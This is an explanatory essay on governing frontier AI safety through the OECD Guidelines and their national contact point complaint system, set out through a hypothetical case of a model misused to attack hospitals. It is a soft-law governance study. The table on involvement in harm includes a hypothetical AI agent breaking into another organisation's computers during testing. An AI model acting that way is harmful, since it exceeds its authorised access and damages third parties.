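# Could the OECD's non-binding code and complaint system govern frontier AI safety across borders?

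## What are the OECD Guidelines, and what is a national contact point?

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct (the Guidelines) are a code of conduct that governments recommend to companies working across borders. Governments adopted the first version in 1976 and the current one in 2023. Each participating government must run a national contact point (NCP), an office that promotes the Guidelines and receives complaints about companies that may not have followed them. An NCP can offer mediation and publish a statement on the case, but it cannot fine a company, award damages or take a product off the market.

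This old system could have a new use in artificial intelligence. Suppose a company in one country trains an AI model, and a criminal gang uses it to shut down hospitals in another. The hospitals and their patients want to hold the developer responsible for its weak safeguards. Courts in their own country may have no power over a company without staff or property there, and any regulator in the developer's country serves a different public. A complaint to an NCP costs nothing to file and can be made against a company in another country. Whether it would help them is much less certain, because the developer can decline to take part.

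A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its safety conduct is what it does to prevent serious harm from those models through testing, security, safeguards, monitoring, incident reporting and release decisions. Most of the main developers are based in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) or China (among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI). Mistral AI, a smaller developer, is based in France. The United States and France take part in the OECD's system, but China does not.

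### What the code covers and how far it reaches

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body founded in 1961 and based in Paris. Its 38 members, listed in the OECD's *Declaration on International Investment and Multinational Enterprises* (2025), are mostly wealthy democracies. They use it to compare policies and agree on common standards, but it has no authority of its own over companies.

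Two of the Guidelines' eleven chapters set out general principles and policies, and the other nine deal with disclosure, human rights, employment, the environment, bribery, consumer interests, science and technology, competition, and tax. The central demand is that companies carry out due diligence, which means continually finding, preventing and reducing the harm linked to their business and accounting for what they have done about it. Since 2023 that demand has expressly covered the development, sale, licensing and use of technology, which is the main basis for applying the Guidelines to AI.

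Governments address the code to companies operating "in or from" their territories and encourage those companies to observe it wherever they do business. A company's home country is the one where it is based, and a host country is one where it operates or where its conduct has effects. A home country that takes part therefore expects its companies to follow the code even in host countries that have never signed up. According to the OECD's annual report on the system, *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), the complaints that NCPs received in 2025 concerned events in 56 countries, 24 of which do not take part in the system.

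Two other features of the text, which the OECD (2023) adopted at a ministerial meeting that June, make the code easier to apply to AI companies. First, it deliberately leaves "multinational enterprise" without a precise definition. The test is mainly whether a company's structure, purpose or activities are international, so a developer that sells access to its model around the world would struggle to argue that the code does not cover it. Second, companies must obey domestic law first, but a government's failure to uphold the standards does not lessen what the code expects of companies in that country. A developer could not excuse poor safeguards by pointing out that the host country had no AI safety law.

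### Why governments chose soft law

The Guidelines are soft law, meaning agreed standards that create expectations but no legal duty for those they address. Governments deliberately chose this form when a more legally binding alternative was under consideration.

In the early 1970s developing countries, organised as the Group of 77, were pressing for a legally binding United Nations code for transnational corporations. Sauvant, an investment scholar who has written a history of those negotiations, describes a code that would have defined the rights and responsibilities of both companies and host governments. OECD members were home to most of the companies concerned. TUAC's *Fifty years of the OECD Guidelines* (2026) recounts how this demand put direct pressure on them, and how trade unions added to it by insisting that governments could not go on freeing investment without rules on corporate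 conduct. (TUAC is the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD, so it is telling its own side's history.)

In *Effective Governance through Decentralized Soft Implementation*, a 2008 study of the Guidelines, the legal scholar Gefion Schuler puts more weight on rich countries' fear that misconduct by multinationals might provoke developing countries into restricting the rights of foreign investors. OECD members needed some gesture of regulation to calm public concern, but most did not want an instrument with legal sanctions.

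These accounts are compatible, and the structure of the 1976 agreement supports them. The Guidelines were one part of a declaration on investment, and in another part governments undertook to treat foreign-owned companies no less favourably than domestic ones. The declaration thus combined a promise to investors with a public statement of how they ought to behave. The UN code was never adopted.

By 2000 the OECD was presenting the Guidelines' non-binding form as a strength. In the foreword to that year's edition, Secretary-General Donald Johnston argued that the Guidelines had important advantages over treaties because governments had negotiated them relatively quickly, they set a high standard, and they came with procedures for follow-up (OECD 2000). Speed is the best supported of these advantages, since the 2000 revision took about two years, while the UN talks lasted much longer and failed.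 It also matters most for AI, which can change a good deal in the time it takes to ratify a treaty.

The high standard achieves less if companies sign up to it but do little to meet it. The OECD's *Large companies need to turn commitments to responsible business conduct into action* (2026) summarises a review of the 10,000 largest listed companies, which found that more than two-thirds had committed to responsible conduct but that implementation was lagging. Critics blame the code's non-binding form. In OECD Watch's *Open letter to the members of the OECD Working Party* (2026), timed for the code's fiftieth anniversary, over 100 human rights and environmental organisations called on governments to adopt and enforce binding measures. TUAC also wants binding implementation.

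### From 1976 to 2023

The first version of the Guidelines had no complaint system like today's. NCPs came later, in 1984 according to the OECD and in 1979 according to TUAC, and for years they were only the first step in a dispute. Schuler explains that they regularly passed disputes up to an OECD committee, which used these disputes to clarify what a provision would mean in future cases. Just over forty cases reached an NCP between 1976 and 2000.

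The 2000 revision made NCPs responsible for handling complaints, which the OECD calls "specific instances". Any interested party could now file one, including NGOs and people affected by a company's conduct. NCPs received about 156 complaints over roughly the next seven years. Schuler takes the increase as evidence that the revised system was more effective, but it only shows that more people were using it.

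In 2011 governments added a chapter on human rights and made due diligence a general expectation across most of the code. Complaints soon cited the human rights chapter more than any other. The 2023 revision added climate change and biodiversity along with the technology provisions, strengthened protection for people who raise concerns about a company, and tightened NCP procedures.

Complaints have since jumped again. NCPs received 120 in 2025, while the previous record was 58 in 2020. Individuals filed 71% of the 2025 complaints, and NCPs turn down complaints from individuals more often than those from unions or NGOs.

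The number of adherents has grown more steadily. An adherent is a government that has committed to promote the Guidelines and run an NCP, whether or not it belongs to the OECD. By the OECD's count, 23 governments adopted the original declaration in 1976, and there were 33 adherents in 2000 and 51 by the 2023 revision. Mauritius joined in September 2024, bringing the total to 52 (OECD, 2024). These are all 38 OECD members and 14 other countries, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

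### Voluntary for companies, binding on governments

Under the first paragraph of Chapter I, companies' observance of the Guidelines is "voluntary and not legally enforceable". A company that ignores them breaks no law by doing so, although the same conduct may break a national law on the same subject.

Governments, by contrast, have legal obligations under the system. An OECD Decision binds every member that does not abstain when the organisation's Council adopts it, and non-members take on the same commitment when they adhere. The OECD's *Decision of the Council on the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises* (2025) requires adherents to set up an NCP, give it the people and money to work effectively, and put it through periodic reviews by other countries' NCPs. NCPs must also co-operate with one another and report to the OECD's Investment Committee, which oversees the system. The Decision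 dates from 2000, and ministers revised it in 2023.

So the only firm obligation is to keep a complaints office open. The duty to fund the NCP takes into account "internal budget capacity and practices", which lets a reluctant finance ministry limit the money. The detailed rules on how an NCP should treat a complaint are in a separate set of Procedures attached to the Decision. Schuler described the 2000 version as binding on adherents. Under the current edition, which the OECD (2023) published with an official commentary, the Procedures create no additional rights or obligations under international law. The commentary uses "will" for an expectation, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for guidance.

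A government that neglects its NCP faces little more than embarrassment. Another adherent, the business or union advisory body, or OECD Watch (a network representing NGOs) can ask the Investment Committee to consider whether an NCP is handling complaints properly. The Committee answers by consensus, and the government concerned takes part. If an NCP has plainly not functioned for a long time, the Committee can make recommendations, ask for a report back, and repeat both steps until it is satisfied.

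The Committee may not reach conclusions about an individual company's conduct. It can correct an NCP's interpretation of the Guidelines, but no OECD body can take over a complaint against a developer and decide it. The outcome for the hospitals in the example would therefore depend heavily on which country's NCP took the case and how that NCP was set up.

### Who sits in a national contact point

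The Decision lets each government choose how to structure its NCP, provided that all NCPs work to an equivalent standard, which the OECD calls functional equivalence. NCPs take four basic forms, and three countries have hybrids of them.

| Form | Who sits in it | Number in 2025 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agency | Officials of one ministry | 20 | Germany: the economics ministry |
| Inter-agency | Officials of several ministries or agencies | 11 | Japan: the foreign, economy and labour ministries |
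| Multipartite | Officials together with outside groups such as business and unions | 14 | France: officials, trade unions and an employers' federation |
| Expert-based | Experts from outside government, whom the government appoints | 4 | Norway: a panel of independent experts |

The single-ministry form is the most common and attracts the most suspicion. Schuler points out that NCPs mostly sat in the departments responsible for foreign investment, so officials who were meant to help their country's companies succeed abroad also judged how those companies behaved there.

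Her example is a pulp mill that the Finnish company Botnia was building in Uruguay. In 2006 an Argentine NGO, the Center for Human Rights and Environment, complained to the Finnish NCP, then part of the trade and industry ministry. The NCP found that Botnia had complied with the Guidelines. The NGO then complained about the NCP to Finland's parliamentary ombudsman, alleging that it had not been impartial because several Finnish-owned enterprises, including the state's export credit agency, had a stake in the project. This doesn't prove that the finding was wrong, but it shows why a complainant from abroad might not trust it. A government that regards its AI companies as a national asset would invite the same doubt.

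Many governments have tried to address the problem by involving outsiders in their NCPs. Sixteen of the 20 single-agency NCPs now have an advisory body, and 85% of all NCPs include business, unions or civil society in their structure. Business is represented in more NCPs (43) than civil society organisations are (33).

Staffing varies even more than structure. The network had the equivalent of 93 full-time staff in 2025, an average of 1.79 per NCP. The best-staffed office had seven, and the smallest had a tenth of one post. Three NCPs had not yet adopted a written procedure for handling complaints. Outside reviews help with some of these problems. In 2025, eight NCPs reported on 68 recommendations from their reviewers, of which they had carried out 36 in full and 25 in part. The recommendations they found hard to implement included those on structure and resources, which governments largely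 decide.

The American NCP, the obvious home-country office for a complaint about OpenAI or Anthropic, reported having between two and three full-time staff. An office that small could not test a frontier model's safeguards itself. The Procedures allow it to seek advice from outside experts and other authorities, and it would have to rely heavily on them in a dispute over AI safety.

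## What happens to a complaint from filing to final statement?

A complaint can pass through five stages, and governments intend the whole process to take about a year. The table follows the Procedures and commentary in the OECD's *Updated Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct* (2023).

| Stage | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | If the complaint concerns several adherents, their NCPs choose one to lead | 2 months |
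| Initial assessment | The lead NCP decides whether the complaint merits further examination | 3 months |
| Good offices | The NCP offers to help the two sides resolve the dispute, usually through mediation | A reasonable period, which the NCP sets after consulting both sides |
| Final statement | The NCP publishes the outcome | 3 months |
| Follow-up | The NCP checks what has become of any agreement or recommendations | The NCP sets its own timetable |

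An NCP should aim to finish within 12 months of receiving a complaint, or within 14 if a lead NCP has to be chosen first. That leaves about six months for good offices, which is also the period that the Ireland NCP's *Complaint Handling Procedures for the Ireland National Contact Point* (2025) allow. (Ireland is a useful example because several American technology companies run their European business from there.)

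NCPs can extend these limits, for instance when a case involves several companies or needs translations. OECD Watch's *National Contact Point complaints*, a guide for people considering filing, puts the usual length of a case at one to three years, plus a year for follow-up. By then a frontier AI developer may well have replaced the model that caused the harm.

The steps a company has most reason to fear are generally optional for NCPs. Under the rules, an NCP that accepts a complaint "will" offer its good offices and "will" publish a statement at the end, but it only "should" keep to the time limits. It "may" publish a view on whether the company observed the Guidelines, so an NCP that never does so is still following the rules.

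### Filing and choosing the lead NCP

Any interested party can file a complaint about past harm, continuing harm or harm that a company's plans may cause. In principle, someone could therefore complain about a developer's safeguards before it releases a model.

The Ireland NCP asks for the facts, the relevant parts of the Guidelines, supporting evidence, any earlier contact with the company and the outcome the complainant wants. An organisation filing for other people needs their authorisation. OECD Watch advises complainants to make a few well-supported claims and leave out weaker ones.

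When a complaint involves several adhering countries, the NCP of the country where the issues arose generally takes the lead, but the NCPs can agree on a different lead if another office is better placed to help resolve the dispute. If the issues arose in a country outside the system, the complaint goes to the NCP of the company's home country. That office may question the company's management at headquarters and contact embassies or local officials, but it has to warn both sides that its options are limited.

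It can be unclear where an issue arose. OECD Watch points out that it could be where people were harmed or at the headquarters where managers made a poor decision. With AI, these may be on different continents, since a developer can decide on its safeguards in California and the hospital that is attacked can be in Europe.

NCPs should consult both sides before they transfer a case. If the NCPs can't agree on which of them should lead, they can ask for help from the chair of the Working Party on Responsible Business Conduct, the group of government representatives that assists the Investment Committee. If they still can't agree, the NCP that received the complaint decides in consultation with the others.

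The choice of lead NCP matters because that NCP runs the case under its own rules. Supporting NCPs may translate documents, comment on drafts or help with meetings, but they don't share control of the outcome. Whether a complainant gets a published view on the company's conduct may therefore depend on which country's NCP leads.

### The initial assessment

The lead NCP first consults both sides and then decides whether the complaint merits further examination. Paragraph 33 of the commentary gives it six things to consider:

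1. who the complainant is, and what interest they have in the matter;
2. whether the issue is material (relevant to the Guidelines) and substantiated (supported by enough credible information);
3. whether the Guidelines cover the company;
4. whether there seems to be a link between the company's activities and the issue;
5. how far the law or parallel proceedings limit what the NCP can contribute;
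6. whether examining the issue would serve the purposes and effectiveness of the Guidelines.

These tests can be easy to pass. The Ireland NCP asks only that the claims and the link to the company be plausible, which it calls a low threshold. Each side can reply once to the other's comments and correct factual errors in the draft. An NCP may accept some claims and reject the rest.

Accepting a complaint does not mean that the NCP has found against the company. Business at OECD, which represents national business federations, wants NCPs to make this very clear. Its brochure for companies, *The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct* (2024), warns that public reports of a case can damage a company's reputation even if nobody establishes a breach.

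Business at OECD and OECD Watch disagree about whether NCPs may apply more than the six tests. Business at OECD says an NCP will check that there is a real problem and that the complainant is genuinely willing to resolve it through mediation. OECD Watch says NCPs should apply only those six. In its view, they should not impose a deadline for filing, make complainants try other remedies first or reject a case because the company refuses to engage.

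The text mostly supports OECD Watch, since willingness to mediate is not on the list. But under the commentary, everyone involved is expected to act in good faith, and the sixth test is broad enough for an NCP to consider a complainant's attitude.

An NCP that rejects a complaint must publish its reasons. It can leave out a party's name if it thinks naming them would be unfair.

### When a court or regulator is already involved

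Parallel proceedings are court cases, investigations or other processes, including complaints to other NCPs, on the same or closely related issues. A serious AI incident would probably lead to several. Under paragraph 35 of the commentary, parallel proceedings that have ended, are under way or are available to the parties do not prevent an NCP from offering its good offices.

The NCP should instead ask whether it could help resolve the issues or improve how the company follows the Guidelines in future. It should also ask whether its involvement would seriously prejudice a party to the other proceedings or put someone in contempt of court. If there is a conflict, it can accept only part of the complaint or suspend the case until the other process ends. It can also consult the court or agency concerned. Ireland's NCP considers partial acceptance or suspension only if it can't accept the complaint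 in full.

In practice, OECD Watch reports that many NCPs have dismissed complaints simply because a parallel proceeding existed. It advises complainants to explain in advance how the two cases differ and what mediation could add. For example, a court might award damages for an attack on a hospital but have no power to make the developer change how it tests its next model. The developer could agree to that change in mediation.

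### Mediation by consent

After accepting a complaint, the NCP offers its good offices. It gives the two sides a place to talk, explains what the Guidelines expect and, if both agree, arranges mediation or conciliation. The NCP may act as the mediator or bring in a professional.

The Ireland NCP hires an external mediator, whom both sides must approve. The mediator, the parties and the NCP agree on terms of reference, which set out the issues to discuss and the desired results. The people who attend must have the authority to carry out whatever they agree. The NCP remains available throughout, partly to make sure that any agreement is compatible with the Guidelines.

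An agreement can cover the company's future conduct, past harm, or both. OECD Watch lists public apologies, new company policies, repairs, stronger safeguards against future harm and financial compensation among the possible terms, though it says compensation is rare.

The process is non-adversarial because the NCP does not act as a court and cannot compel anyone to take part. Either side can refuse or leave mediation. Under the commentary, both sides should still act in good faith, which includes responding on time, describing the case honestly, taking no reprisals and giving "serious consideration" to an offer of good offices. A company could seriously consider an offer and still decline it, so the NCP would have to judge whether a particular refusal showed bad faith.

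Business at OECD argues that companies and their critics may find a solution more constructively through an NCP than in court, and that trust between them helps make this possible. OECD Watch also sees the system's focus on dialogue as a strength, but objects that a company usually faces no formal consequences if it agrees to mediate and later pulls out.

What happens after a company refuses mediation depends largely on which NCP leads the case. The Ireland NCP examines the complaint itself, as it also does when talks fail. It tells both sides what steps it plans to take and may ask ministries, embassies, state agencies and NGOs for information or seek independent advice. It then publishes recommendations and, in some cases, a decision on whether the company breached the Guidelines. The OECD's Procedures require only a public statement at this point, so another NCP could record the refusal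 and close the case with general advice.

Even in a full examination, an NCP has no power to demand internal documents. If a developer refused to co-operate, the NCP would have to rely on public information and whatever the complainants and other authorities could provide.

### What stays confidential

The parties may normally tell the public that a complaint exists. The commentary also encourages NCPs to let the parties publish the original complaint and say what stage the case has reached. Almost everything else is confidential unless the parties agree otherwise. Neither side may reveal facts or arguments it learned from the other during the proceedings, even after the case closes. The OECD Procedures exempt information that is already public, that its owner agrees to release, or that national law requires the party to disclose.

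By default, the NCP should show each side all the relevant facts and arguments it receives from the other. A party can make a reasonable request to withhold something, such as a trade secret or the name of a person who might face reprisals, and the NCP should then help prepare a redacted version. As far as possible, the NCP should not base important parts of its decision on material that only one side has seen.

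Ireland's NCP is stricter and will not consider information that it cannot share between the parties in some form. This protects complainants from secret evidence, but in a dispute over AI safety, a developer might have unpublished test results that support its case and also show how to get around its safeguards. If the parties couldn't agree on a safe way to share the results, the NCP would have to leave them out. Documents the developer gave the NCP could also be released under Ireland's freedom of information law.

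Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to admit a problem, but the public may never hear about it. If a developer revealed a safety flaw during mediation, the complainants could not warn other users unless one of the exceptions applied.

Campaigning during a case has long caused conflict. Some NCPs believe it makes companies less willing to talk, and some treat it as a breach of confidentiality or good faith. OECD Watch replies that NCPs go beyond the OECD's guidance when they dismiss a complaint over any public comment, and that publicity can give a company a reason to engage. According to the Irish rules, publicity can help or harm the talks, depending on the context and how a party goes about it.

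### The final statement

Every complaint that completes the process should end with a public statement. The OECD Procedures distinguish three kinds, and each has to describe the issues and, as appropriate, each side's position.

- If the NCP rejects the complaint after its initial assessment, the statement explains what the NCP did and why it decided not to continue.
- If the parties reach an agreement, the statement describes how the NCP helped and when they agreed. It reveals the terms only as far as both sides allow. The NCP may add recommendations.
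- If there is no agreement, or one side refuses to take part, the statement explains why the NCP accepted the complaint, what it did to help and how the parties engaged. The NCP should also make recommendations where relevant.

Both sides can comment on a draft, but the NCP decides whether to change it.

In a recommendation, the NCP says what a company should do in future. In a determination, it goes further and publishes its view on whether the company observed the Guidelines. Under paragraph 44 of the commentary, the NCP may choose to issue a determination where it is appropriate and relevant to resolving the issues. National law and the NCP's own rules must also allow it. The Procedures mention determinations only in connection with cases that end without full agreement, so a company that settles every issue has a good chance of avoiding one.

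OECD Watch wants NCPs to announce at the outset that they will issue determinations where applicable, because the prospect of a determination gives companies a reason to negotiate seriously. It adds that determinations clarify what the Guidelines mean and publicly recognize what happened to complainants. Determinations could be especially useful in AI, where few earlier cases show what adequate safeguards look like.

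Business at OECD stresses that the procedure is an offer of help, and its brochure describes judgments on the merits as something some NCPs do but the Guidelines do not explicitly mention. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 text, which expressly lets an NCP set out its views on whether the company observed the Guidelines. A better argument for caution is that a company may speak less freely to an office that could later publish a verdict on it.

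Paragraph 44 also allows an NCP, where appropriate, to tell other government agencies whether the parties engaged in good faith. The NCP should be open with the parties about doing so. This power concerns behaviour during the complaint process, so a developer with poor safeguards could still earn a good report for co-operating. Separately, the commentary encourages NCPs to share relevant statements with other parts of government, so a critical determination could reach an export credit agency or a trade ministry.

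Government agencies decide what to do with the information they receive from National Contact Points (NCPs). An OECD recommendation encourages governments to consider whether a company has dealt with NCPs in good faith when it seeks trade advocacy, economic diplomacy or similar support. According to Business at OECD, certain export credit agencies already take NCP statements into account, and a few countries deny diplomatic support to companies that refuse an NCP's offer to help resolve a complaint. It says these are national policy decisions with no basis in the Guidelines.

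After the final statement, the NCP follows up where relevant by asking for written updates or holding meetings, and it should publish what it learns. OECD Watch says follow-up statements usually appear about 12 months after the final statement. The NCP may skip follow-up if the parties decline it or agree that they have fully resolved the issues. If a company has not done what it promised, the NCP can report this but cannot make the company comply.

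### Why all NCPs need to work equally well

Functional equivalence matters because the lead NCP applies its own rules to the whole case. Under the Procedures, NCPs should achieve it by being visible, accessible, transparent, accountable, impartial and equitable, predictable, and compatible with the Guidelines.

A cross-border complaint may stall if the NCP in the country where the harm occurred is slow or inactive, even if the company's home country has an effective NCP. A company could also follow the Guidelines less carefully in countries where it expects no scrutiny.

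The network is still some way from functional equivalence. The OECD's *2023 Annual Report on NCP Activity* counted four NCPs that had done no promotional work and had not received a complaint in five years. OECD Watch's *NCP Evaluations*, last updated in February 2025, score each office on 38 indicators covering its organisation, communication and complaint handling. OECD Watch suggests that complainants look at these scores when more than one NCP could take their case, which they would have little reason to do if the offices were equivalent in practice.

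An NCP that is unsure how to interpret the Guidelines can seek advice while a case is open. It first asks the OECD's Secretariat how other NCPs have handled similar cases, and can then ask the Working Party. The advice is confidential and non-binding. An NCP that received its first complaint about a frontier model would have good reason to ask, although the Secretariat would have few precedents to offer.

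### Checks on a weak NCP

The most routine check on an NCP is peer review by other countries' NCPs. OECD Watch notes that reviews were voluntary under the 2011 rules and became mandatory in 2023, but the first mandatory cycle could not begin until the Working Party agreed how to run it.

Requiring peer reviews does not guarantee their quality. In an undated statement, *Implementation of recommendations to strengthen upcoming peer review processes*, OECD Watch looked back on nine years of taking part in the reviews. It complained of serious gaps in them and said that many civil society groups had lost confidence in them. Reviewers also assess an NCP's overall performance, so a review offers little to someone whose own complaint has gone wrong.

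The remedy for a badly handled complaint is what the OECD calls a substantiated submission, a formal request to the Investment Committee. Complainants cannot make one themselves, so they have to persuade a body that can, such as OECD Watch, to do it.

OECD Watch filed the first submission in November 2017. It concerned the Australian NCP's handling of a complaint by two human rights organisations, the Human Rights Law Centre and RAID, against the security company G4S. The Committee replied a year later (OECD Watch, 2018). *Recommendations to strengthen the substantiated submission process*, which OECD Watch wrote while the review was under way, praised the review's rigour but asked for a fairer, more open and more predictable procedure.

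If the Committee corrects an NCP's interpretation of the Guidelines in a closed case, the NCP does not have to reopen it, so the correction mostly helps future complainants. The Committee will not review an NCP's other findings, and it may not judge the company.

Before making recommendations about an NCP that has stopped functioning, the Committee reviews the NCP's last two annual reporting cycles for signs such as a persistent lack of resources, no promotional work, long delays or missing reports.

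The need for consensus weakens the Committee's powers. Under the commentary, a government whose NCP is being criticised is expected to join the consensus "except in exceptional circumstances", but it decides for itself which circumstances qualify. A government determined to protect its NCP, or to protect a company the NCP had treated gently, could therefore block a critical response.

### Reactions to the 2023 changes

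Before the revision, OECD Watch asked governments to standardise complaint handling and raise the minimum requirements for every NCP (*Gaps must be addressed via revision of the OECD Guidelines’ Procedural Guidance*). Governments met these requests only in part.

Marian Ingrams of SOMO, a Dutch centre for research on multinationals, gives the fullest assessment from civil society in *The 2023 Update of the OECD Guidelines sets Stronger Standards for Companies*. She welcomed the clearer role for NCPs in addressing past harm, the expectation that settlements be compatible with the Guidelines, the stronger rule on follow-up and the new way to ask the OECD for help with interpretation. Her main criticism was that most of the good practice in the text is only recommended. Governments did not require or even encourage NCPs to issue determinations, or to ask other ministries to impose consequences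 on companies that act in bad faith. She concluded that each NCP's effectiveness would still depend on its government's political will.

Trade unions were less impressed. UNI Global Union's *UNI summary of OECD Guidelines update* found very few procedural improvements: small advances on confidentiality and a "very small step" on determinations, but nothing that would give companies a new incentive to mediate. Unions are still asking for changes. TUAC's *The way forward for the OECD Guidelines for MNEs on RBC* (2026), published for the code's fiftieth anniversary, proposes more ways to strengthen how the Guidelines work in practice.

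Business at OECD asked for a shared understanding that the procedure exists to help both sides find a solution, and it has long argued for practical, flexible Guidelines. The optional wording that disappointed the unions and NGOs suits that aim.

Because the wording is optional, governments can choose how active to make their NCPs. Ireland's 2025 rules provide for an external mediator, an examination if mediation fails and a possible finding of breach, none of which the OECD requires. But a government can also keep its NCP passive under the same wording. OECD Watch called the lack of firmer requirements for NCPs the update's biggest failing, and argued that it made laws requiring companies to carry out due diligence more urgent than ever.

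## What do the Guidelines ask of a frontier AI developer?

An NCP has to assess a company against the text of the Guidelines, and none of the eleven chapters is about AI safety. Chapter IX, on science, technology and innovation, comes closest, but AI appears only in its commentary. A complaint about a frontier developer would have to draw on several chapters that apply to all kinds of companies. The most important is Chapter II, on general policies, because the others rely on its account of due diligence.

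### Looking for harm before it happens

Paragraph A11 of Chapter II sets out the general due diligence standard, which covers "actual and potential adverse impacts", meaning harm to people, the environment or society. Because potential impacts count, a developer should look for dangers in a model before they cause harm. In its commentary, the OECD lets companies include due diligence in their ordinary risk management only if they consider risks to other people as well as to the business, so a developer that assessed only its exposure to lawsuits would fall short.

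Paragraph 20 of the commentary is especially useful for complaints about AI safeguards. A company examining a product's risks should consider its intended use and any "reasonably foreseeable improper use or misuse". Paragraph 112 repeats this wording for technology. A developer therefore could not defend itself just by pointing to terms of use that prohibited hacking. It would have to argue that the attack was not reasonably foreseeable, which would be difficult if its own tests had shown that the model could help with one.

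Under the Guidelines, the effort a company makes should match the severity and likelihood of the harm. If it can't deal with every risk at once, it should use the same two factors to decide which to deal with first. For a frontier model, the most severe risks may not be the most likely. Helping someone make a biological weapon would be extremely severe but perhaps unlikely, while giving bad medical advice is less severe and much more common. The Guidelines contain no formula for weighing severity against likelihood.

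### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

What a company should do about harm depends on how it is involved. Paragraphs A12 and A13 distinguish three kinds of involvement, which the table illustrates with hypothetical AI cases.

| Involvement | Meaning | Hypothetical example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | The company's own activities are enough to produce the harm | During a test, a developer's AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers | Stop or prevent the harm, and provide or co-operate in a remedy |
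| Contributing | The company plays a substantial part in harm by someone else, for instance by making it easier | A developer releases a model with weak safeguards, and a gang uses it in an attack | Stop contributing, try to reduce the remaining harm, and provide or co-operate in a remedy |
| Directly linked | The company has not contributed, but a business relationship connects its product to the harm | A business customer misuses a model that has sound safeguards | Use its influence over the customer; it need not provide a remedy |

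The hospitals in the opening example would want to show that the developer contributed to the attack, because they could not expect a remedy from a developer that was only directly linked to it. Under the commentary, a contribution must be substantial, which rules out "minor or trivial" ones.

The *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (the AI Guidance), a handbook that the OECD (2026) published in February, uses scenarios to illustrate when a developer might contribute to harm caused by a customer. In one, Company X sells an AI system that monitors workers and flags signs of discontent. The buyer, which authorities have already fined for union busting, uses it to identify and dismiss people who are organising a union. Company X contributes to the harm because the intended use was likely to cause it, the product lacked sufficient safeguards and the buyer had a bad record. In another,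 a university obtains the same system for a study of productivity but also uses it to monitor its own staff without their consent. Company X does not substantially facilitate this harm, because it had no reason to expect problems from the stated use or the customer.

A developer would probably compare the hospital attack to the university scenario, arguing that it sold a general-purpose tool for lawful use and that the gang hid its intentions. The hospitals would reply that the safeguards were weak and the misuse foreseeable. They could point out that, under the AI Guidance, numerous reports of misuse of similar systems are a sign that harm is likely. Their case would be strong if criminals had already used models this way and the developer had done little about it, but much weaker if this was the first attack of its kind.

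How the gang obtained the model also matters. A business relationship can include anyone who buys, licenses or uses a company's product, even through a reseller. Individual consumers generally fall outside the definition, although a company can still contribute to harm that they cause. If the gang had stolen the model, there would be no business relationship, so there would be no direct link. The hospitals would have to argue that the developer contributed to the attack through poor security. They could cite Chapter IV, on human rights, by arguing that the attack threatened patients' rights to life and health. The commentary to that chapter would help them because it counts omissions as activities.

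A company's involvement in harm can change over time. The AI Guidance describes a firm that buys training data from a supplier whose workers suffer psychological harm from labelling graphic images. The firm is at first directly linked to the harm, but may contribute to it if it keeps buying and does nothing about the harm. By the same reasoning, a developer that learned of a customer's cyberattacks and kept serving that customer could go from being directly linked to the attacks to contributing to them.

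Paragraph 24 of the commentary recognises that companies may lose influence over a product once they have sold it, and that prevention may then be particularly important before and at the point of sale. This is especially true for developers that let people download their models. The AI Guidance suggests that a company could pressure a customer by withholding updates, technical support or servers, but someone running a downloaded copy may need none of these. Almost everything the developer can do to prevent misuse therefore has to happen before release.

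### Technology, consumers and disclosure

Chapter IX extends due diligence to technology, and governments kept its scope broad so that it would remain relevant to future inventions. Companies that license technology should include appropriate safeguards against harm. Under paragraph 111 of the commentary, they should also try to identify people who might misuse civilian technology.

Under paragraph 113, companies developing new technology should, as far as is feasible, anticipate the "ethical, legal, labour, social and environmental challenges" it raises, and share information with local regulators and workers' representatives. The list omits safety, although serious accidents would create most of the listed problems. The same paragraph encourages companies to consider the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which governments adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024, and whose principles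 include making AI robust, secure, safe and accountable. A complainant could use the Recommendation to show what responsible development involves, but because companies are only "encouraged to consider" it, each principle is not a separate expectation under the Guidelines.

Chapter VIII, on consumers, comes closest to setting a safety standard. Under it, a company's products should not pose an "unreasonable risk" to consumers' health or safety, including when people misuse them in foreseeable ways. This standard would fit a complaint about a chatbot that encouraged a user to harm himself. It would be less useful to hospital patients, who were not the developer's customers.

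The consumer chapter also covers misleading statements and omissions. Claims about a product should rest on adequate evidence and, where applicable, proper tests. If a developer advertised a model as safe after its own testers had found serious problems, a complainant could challenge the advertising without proving that the model had hurt anyone.

Chapter III, on disclosure, separates information for investors from information about responsible conduct. Companies should tell investors about material "foreseeable risk factors", broadly those that could affect an investor's decisions. This recommendation is mainly for companies with publicly traded shares, though it may also be useful for others. Under paragraph 3, companies should also communicate information about their responsible conduct, which can include the risks they found, how they ranked them and what they did about them. But under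 paragraph 35 of the commentary, they need not normally publish anything that could endanger their competitive position. A developer could rely on this to withhold detailed test results, and an NCP would find it hard to tell a real trade secret from an embarrassing result.

### What the AI Guidance adds

The OECD wrote the AI Guidance to help companies apply both the Guidelines and the Recommendation on AI. The guidance addresses three groups: suppliers of data, computing power, money and other inputs; companies that design, develop, deploy or operate AI systems; and companies that use AI in their own business. A frontier developer belongs mainly to the second group but can belong to all three, for example if it also supplies a model to other developers and uses that model to write its own software.

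For each of the six steps of due diligence, the OECD gives practical examples. Those most relevant to a frontier developer include the following:

1. **Policies and management.** Give senior managers responsibility for AI risks, set thresholds for low, medium and high risk, and create procedures for incidents and whistleblowers.
2. **Finding risks.** Keep a register of AI systems, review test results, and consult outside experts and people whom a system may affect.
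3. **Preventing harm.** Use red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave, and consider releasing the system gradually.
4. **Tracking results.** Document tests and share information about incidents with governments, researchers, workers and affected communities.
5. **Communicating.** Publish significant risks, details of evaluations and, where relevant, information about attempts to get around safeguards.
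6. **Providing a remedy.** Restore people to their previous position where possible, through measures such as compensation, medical care, an apology or permanently shutting down the system.

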